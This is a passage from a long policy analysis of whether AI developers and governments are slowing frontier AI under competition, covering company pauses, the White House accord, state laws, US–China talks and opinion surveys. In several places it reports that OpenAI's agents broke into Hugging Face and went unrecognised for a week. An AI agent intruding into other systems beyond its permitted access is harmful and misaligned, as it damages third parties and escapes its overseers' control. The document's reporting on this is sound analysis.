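At the recent rate, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, a fifth of the gap between closed and open-weight models. This is close to the most progress that the delay itself could prevent, since other research continues, and Lifland's group estimated the effect at only days. Moving the staff may slow progress more. A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but the company is taking them mainly from the teams that make its models more capable.

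Outsiders could verify very little of this. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, but they were studying the July attack, not checking whether training had stopped. A fall in a data centre's electricity use might reveal a halt, unless the company used the chips for other work. Anthropic is in a somewhat better position because it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm that pretraining has not started. Shareholders can also sue a listed company that misleads them about something so important to its business. Even then, outsiders could not tell how much of the six weeks the company would have needed anyway, since large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons.

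The other large developers did less, at least in public, though Meta is the clearest exception. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Hassabis and Musk both endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours. However, neither Google nor xAI seems to have announced a pause in training that autumn. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September, but this limits who can misuse the model and does not slow the development of the next one.

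So companies can hold back even when they have rivals. However, the pauses were short, and the companies were at or near the front when they took them. These cases don't show what a developer would do if stopping meant falling behind permanently.

### Commercial pressure

Anthropic's stock-market listing makes some of the competitive pressure measurable. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 1,300% more than a year earlier, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, and that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. That commitment equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, and Anthropic owes most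 of it however business goes. If customers keep moving to the newest model, a company with such high fixed costs can't postpone its next one for long. Falling prices add to the strain. OpenAI cut some of its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic lowered the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic admits in its October prospectus for investors that its models may improve more slowly because it takes precautions that some rivals do not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not pace development alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement. Five weeks after publishing the prospectus, Anthropic announced a unilateral delay. The delay is short enough to fit the company's business plan, but it also gives some support to Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic understates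 in the prospectus how much it will sacrifice for safety.

Anthropic's investors have limited power to vote for faster development. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors have more influence through the money Anthropic still needs. The listing and a private sale of shares raised over $107 billion, about a quarter of its commitments for chips and servers. The founders and many employees also own shares, so pressure can come from inside the company too.

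OpenAI chose not to list its shares in 2026. According to Berkowitz, Altman said that the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better while private. Yeni Şafak gives a more commercial reason, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Both reasons can be true. OpenAI still needed investors' money as a private company, and The Paypers reports that it was hurrying to secure it before Anthropic's listing.

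Critics see commercial motives in the calls for restraint. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that Anthropic suggested a slowdown in June, days after it had filed confidentially to go public, and that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing". Anthropic's prospectus spends 93 of its 335 pages on risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But companies list risks largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of either marketing or sincerity.

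Sacks said in September that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not slow down voluntarily, their appeals would turn out to be a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. Since then, both have held back in ways that no law required. A company that wanted to shut out competitors would gain more from a rule that restricted those competitors than from a delay that restricted only itself. But a six-week delay is also a fairly easy way to win trust before lawmakers write the rules, so the companies' restraint only partly rebuts his claim.

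### Did good practice spread?

Safety frameworks are the strongest evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That looks like imitation, and Anthropic's recruits may have contributed to it in the way Amodei describes. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the following February. Meta published one, and xAI a draft, only days before the deadline. Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and to report on new models by the time they release them. Anthropic's example therefore seems to have influenced the companies closest to it, while the others waited for governments to ask.

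The safety frameworks that spread between companies were also weaker than they first appeared. By April 2025, those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had a common format, but all three allowed for looser safeguards if rivals were less careful. The companies may or may not have copied this provision from each other.

Safeguards against biological weapons spread quickly. Anthropic introduced stricter ones with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make such a weapon. OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies accepted the extra cost despite competition. However, their models were reaching similar ability at about the same time, and each company's framework called for such safeguards, so OpenAI might have acted in July without Anthropic's example.

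Promises to use embedded evaluators spread even faster. Amodei committed Anthropic to them on 12 September, and Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The Hugging Face attack, the approaching congressional elections and the threat of harsher laws are more likely causes than recruitment, which can hardly explain such a quick change. All three would have put pressure on OpenAI even if Anthropic had done nothing.

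Customers seem to have mattered least. Amodei says that they sometimes push companies towards better practice, as job candidates do, but he gives no example. The most powerful customer, the US government, has sometimes pushed the other way. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warned investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to buy later or not at all. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said that the agreement contained similar limits. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits like Anthropic's even though Anthropic lost the business, but outsiders cannot easily check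 how similar the two sets of limits are in practice.

### The missing comparison

The frontier AI industry has always had competition, so nobody can say how much safety work the same companies would have done without rivals. Developers do far more safety work now than in 2023, even though the race is closer. But they also have more money and more dangerous models, so the trend doesn't show how competition affects safety work. Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. In 2025 xAI was behind the leaders and less careful about its documents, which fits theoretical models in which laggards take more risks, but it may also just reflect how Musk runs his companies.

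Competition has also helped fund some safety work. A group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted to build AI more safely, and the company funds its research largely with money from customers and investors, for which it competes with its rivals. A single developer might take more time, but it would have less reason to fear that staff would leave for a more careful company. Having no rivals does not make an organisation careful, either. The Soviet nuclear industry had no competitors at home, and its engineers had known for years about a dangerous flaw in the control rods when the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986.

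## How governments have behaved under competition

A company that slows down has to worry about every rival, but a government can slow all the companies on its territory at once and then worry only about those abroad. Governments have rarely used this power on frontier developers, and American officials often give competition with China as the reason. But rival governments have also passed AI laws and begun to talk to each other about accidents.

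### Trump's case against a slowdown

Trump usually cites growth as his reason for refusing to slow AI development. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). In November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he conceded it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*).

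Trump's officials put more weight on China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, says American developers must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In May 2025, an interviewer asked JD Vance, the vice president, whether the government could pause AI if it had to. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

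Trump has also told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In American government documents the term now covers all AI, including ordinary chatbots, so the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human ability.

### The White House accord

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The text is one page long, and the companies agreed in it to four layers of control:

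1. They monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, including the risk that a model helps with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, and make sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

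Nothing in the accord is legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The government appoints no auditor, there is no common testing method, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). A company could meet the accord's terms with a lenient auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The four layers would have covered the failures at OpenAI in July, when staff saw warnings and kept testing, but they don't limit how fast anyone builds the next model.

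The accord leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. It is also public, unlike the rules for frontier models that officials discussed with the leading developers at the White House in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers were unhappy that those rules were private. An administration that opposes regulation has therefore produced rules that the largest companies know and their smaller competitors don't, which is close to what critics of regulatory capture fear.

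### State laws and the attempts to override them

Without a general federal law, some states have passed their own. California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They must not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state limits how capable a model may become or requires permission to train one.

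The technology industry and the Trump administration have tried several times to stop states from making such laws:

- In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.
- In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
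- In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore void. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to set aside state law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

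Only Congress can clearly override state laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. A June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The version Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would stop states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Disclosure and incident reports are also the main subjects of the California and New York laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive.

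The industry's case for one national rulebook is mostly about cost. The CCIA, a tech trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure rests on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). CCIA head Matt Schruers also argues that conflicting state rules hurt small companies most. Opposition comes from Republicans as well as Democrats. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

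### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. The bill would ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

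A bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders would stop all development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)).

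The definition would be hard to apply, because a regulator would have to judge before training whether a system would be able to disempower humanity. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the department was set up. A president who disliked the law could staff the department with people who approved everything, or could leave it without staff. The pause might then drag on, as the American suspension of fetal research did when its ethics committee lost its funding.

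To address the China problem, the sponsors would make a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy, backed by export controls. But the American pause would begin before any other country had agreed to anything, so for a time the United States would rely on its lead.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That improves the bill's chances of a hearing more than its chances of becoming law, because overriding a veto by Trump would take 290 votes in the House, if every member voted, and 67 in the Senate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds support in both parties for mandatory safety rules for frontier developers, which seem more likely than a ban.

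### What China says and what it regulates

China regulated generative AI before the United States did. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has usually had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. It must also keep the output in line with "core socialist values". The rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they can delay a release but don't restrain the training or internal use that worries supporters of pacing. The rules' purpose is largely political censorship. Still, China made its companies wait for permission during a technological contest, which American officials say a competitor can't risk doing.

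Chinese officials describe the contest differently from American officials. The State Council's 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but officials have recently put more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy and giving other countries access to it. In January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, told the World Economic Forum that disorderly competition between countries would be a "grey rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. In July, the premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

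Chinese leaders talk about human control of AI in language close to Amodei's. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This is compatible with pacing but doesn't commit China to any speed. Such statements also suit a country that is behind and wants access to foreign chips. Not all Chinese companies share their government's emphasis on practical uses. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, laid out a path to superintelligence in September 2025.

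### The American lead and the controls on chips

Estimates of how far behind China is in AI differ. Epoch AI used test results to estimate an average gap of seven months. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that the gap was three to six months. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind, but that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could go beyond the frontier. That same month, Justin Lin, then head of model development at Alibaba, said there was at most a 20% chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic in the next three to five years.

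Jensen Huang, who wants to sell chips to China, has said China is "nanoseconds" behind. Bessent, who is defending limits on those sales, thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. Both men have reasons to favor their figures, but they are also talking about different things. A country can be years behind in making chips and months behind in making models if its companies buy, rent or smuggle foreign chips, or use the ones they have more efficiently.

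The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Supporters of pacing see the controls as a way to gain time. A seven-month lead, or about 30 weeks, would allow five delays like Anthropic's before China caught up, if each delay shortened the lead by the full six weeks and China's pace did not change.

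There is some evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Enforcement is patchy, though. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues report a push in Congress for tighter controls in the annual defence bill. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those for data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power.

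Critics say the controls intensify the race, partly because they push China to make its own chips. Since December 2025 Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a chip one step below its best, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Bessent says China has ordered few because it is trying to build its own supply. If it succeeds, the controls will lose most of their effect. A government that expects its lead to shrink also has a reason to build the most powerful systems while it is still ahead, whereas supporters of pacing want it to use the lead to slow down.

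The controls also make American talk of cooperation harder to believe. The Chinese government sees them as an attempt to hold China back, and they remained one of the main disputes when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This loss of trust would matter a great deal in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, where each side shows restraint only if it expects the other to. But lifting the controls would not necessarily build trust, and it would shorten the lead that makes an American slowdown politically conceivable. The critics have a stronger case that controls are a poor substitute for an agreement than that they cause the race.

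### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

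In November, Bessent said he expected the channel to let the United States and China promptly warn each other of serious incidents, and expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Before leaving for Shenzhen, he said the two sides would advance the dialogue there but should have no illusions about their differences (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

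A warning channel between governments could stop one from mistaking an accident for an attack. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they could as easily have broken into a Chinese company. But a government can only pass on what its companies have noticed and reported, and OpenAI didn't know for a week after the break-in that its own agents were responsible.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement released after the talks included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In November 2024, Biden and Xi had put in writing that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newer understanding covers far more, but an oral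 promise described by one side is easy to reinterpret. The two presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Rivalry has produced some governance, because neither government wants an accident by the other to start a war. Their talks so far have covered warnings, testing and military use, but neither has offered to slow AI development if the other does.

### Europe and Britain

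The European Union passed the most extensive AI law of any large economy in 2024 and has since postponed part of it. Duties for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants or assessing borrowers, were due to take effect in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards weren't ready and that it wanted to lighten the burden on European companies, which it fears are falling behind American and Chinese ones.

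Competition therefore weakened the European law, but not the part most relevant to loss of control. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These duties apply to American companies that sell in Europe, so the EU can regulate frontier developers even though it has few of its own.

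Britain has chosen to seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" at the summit he will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. He has named four principles:

- People must be able to oversee AI systems and intervene.
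- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts must be able to assess how well the companies manage risks.
- The public must benefit.

The AI Security Institute is due to propose technical standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

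None of the four principles limits the pace of AI development, though a limit could hardly be enforced without independent assessment. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan also needs the United States and China, but Trump had rejected global regulation eleven days before Burnham presented the plan. Burnham admits that the world can't wait until the summit. The compact would come too late to prevent the botnet that Amodei thinks possible by September 2027. Britain could pass a law sooner, but its government has decided to wait, which gives the least willing G20 member some power over British rules.

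Governments find it easier to cooperate on keeping an advantage over outsiders than on restraining themselves. Trump objects to "globalist" rules, but four days before he spoke at APEC, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India and Japan, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains.

### Has the need to beat China blocked rules?

In at least one case, a government gave competition as its reason for opposing AI regulation. Trump wrote in his executive order of December 2025 that the United States was in a race with adversaries, and that its AI companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. The Justice Department and xAI then sued over Colorado's AI law, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that the Electronic Privacy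 Information Center says lacks many important safety and testing requirements. The race was only part of the cause of this change. Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the original law from the time he signed it in 2024, and local businesses had lobbied against it.

The argument failed elsewhere. The Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, although its supporters had warned of losing to China. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act within two weeks of Trump's order, though in a weaker form than the legislature had passed. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after the CCIA had asked him to veto it. The argument may have had little effect on these rules because they take up little of developers' time. An incident report takes hours to write, while the American lead is months long. Competition with China is a serious objection to a long pause by the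 United States alone, but it is a poor objection to disclosure or audits.

The argument about competition with China has probably mattered most in Washington, where Congress has passed no binding safety law for frontier AI developers. The rivalry makes inaction easier to defend but doesn't fully explain it. Congress didn't pass such a law under Biden either, and it has been slow to regulate technology companies on issues where China hardly came up, such as privacy.

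Some scholars doubt that there is a race of the kind American politicians describe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to be first to superintelligence, and that talk of a race could bring one about. Companies have used the idea of a race to argue for policies that would benefit them. In March 2025 OpenAI cited competition with China in asking the White House both to override state AI laws and to protect its right to train on copyrighted material. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has used the same rivalry to argue for selling chips to China, while Anthropic, which would gain from weaker Chinese competitors, has used it to argue against such sales.

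Warnings about Chinese competition can be true even when they benefit the people making them. Chinese models are close behind American ones, and Chinese companies, at least, want to catch up. But that benefit is a reason to ask, each time someone cites China to oppose a rule, how much the rule would reduce the American lead. The Trump administration doesn't always put the lead first, since it allows chip sales to China in exchange for a share of the revenue. Bessent has also named a limit that he thinks rivals can share, saying that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

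## What experts, employees and the public say about pace

Nearly two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters that AI development is moving too fast, but Trump refuses to slow it. AI researchers are much more divided, and even the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* disagree about what should happen next. Surveys can indicate what voters might accept and what insiders fear, but not whether slowing down would work, because no respondent has seen a long slowdown tried.

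### What AI researchers want

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses went into the analysis. The survey asked respondents which worldwide pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The share who chose a much slower pace rose from 5% in 2023 to 9%.

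The median researcher also gave a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who believes this could still want faster progress if they think the benefits are worth the risk or that delay would not reduce it.

The question behind the 10% median covered both human extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. People often leave out the second part when they quote the figure. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view was roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it".

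Researchers' median estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). This doubling exaggerates the change, because the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few people changing their answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more in 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that the 2023 figure was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording.

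The choice of respondents makes a much bigger difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk* describes a public event at Harvard whose audience answered nearly the same question beforehand. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, probably in large part because people who go to such events are already worried.

A milder form of the same bias could affect AI Impacts' results, since nine in ten of the researchers it invited did not take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have made the method look weaker than it is. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in 2023, but that can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to reply. Asking about extinction may also make people take it more seriously. In another study, cited by Portfolio, over 4,000 AI researchers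 described their main concern in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk.

Staff of frontier developers are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because their companies publish less than they used to. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives some idea of their views. It is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The university researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth. That may be because company staff see newer models, or because people who expect explosive growth go to work at these companies.

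All these answers came before the incidents of 2026. The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October, and almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. More than half favoured slowing or stopping, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which apparently describes the same survey. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the survey is little evidence that researchers have changed their minds since 2024.

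Experts give higher probabilities for smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, they gave only five risks a chance that high. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%, which few of the experts can have meant. One event could count under several risks, and people who rate risks one at a time may not check the combined probability.

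### Forecasts decades apart

AI Impacts also asks researchers when there will be an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But their 2024 answer for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart.

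The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Yet 22% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey said that AGI already exists. The gap is partly due to different definitions. Cybernews asked about a system that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, while the institute asked about one that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

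The panel's answers are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after criticism. The share and the probability are different, because every expert could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would not choose "rapid".

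These dates affect how much a delay would help. Amodei wants an extra year or two. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in two years, two more years would double the time to prepare. If it would arrive in 2050, they would add only about 8% to that time, and governments would do better to train auditors and write laws now and save a slowdown for later. But a government that plans for 2050 and is wrong can't get the lost time back, and forecasters have often had to move their dates earlier. The estimated date in the AI Impacts surveys came 19 years closer in eight years.

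### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The employees wrote only that society "may need the option to buy time".

The statement had 1,171 signatories on 29 July, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives the number as more than 1,200. The signatories include Amodei and Pachocki, as well as the chief scientist of Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement.

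Seventy-six of the signatories added personal comments, and their views differ considerably. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and said the world must coordinate to slow it down. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't be excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants developers to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

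Because this was a petition, the number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agree. Nobody has published how many people saw the statement and declined to sign. Google alone has well over 100,000 employees, most of whom don't work on frontier models. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed, employees risked little by signing. The list does show that many senior people are willing to say publicly that their own industry may need to slow down, which is evidence against the claim that only outsiders worry.

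Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. The leader of one of Anthropic's safety research teams then said publicly that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years, according to Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*. Both were speaking for themselves, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree.

### What Americans tell pollsters

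In three national polls in 2026, similar majorities of Americans said AI is advancing too quickly. The sources are Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, Economist/YouGov (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
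|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Economist/YouGov, 1,604 people | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The Hugging Face attack and Amodei's first essay both came between the last two polls, but neither seems to have changed many people's views. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had already risen from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was again 52% in June 2026. So the change in 2026 was mainly among company leaders, who moved closer to what most voters already thought.

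Democrats and Republicans may be diverging on the pace of AI. In the June poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. Republicans may have followed Trump, who in September dismissed the idea of a slowdown, but the two pollsters may also have reached different people.

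Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, in which 72% of 1,001 American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. Three years later, no federal law limits the pace. Voters may want a slowdown but not care enough to choose a candidate for it. They also have no obvious party to turn to, since only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought their own party was better at handling AI. Many also like the products. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 survey of 1,770 adults in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

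### When the question mentions China, jobs or cures

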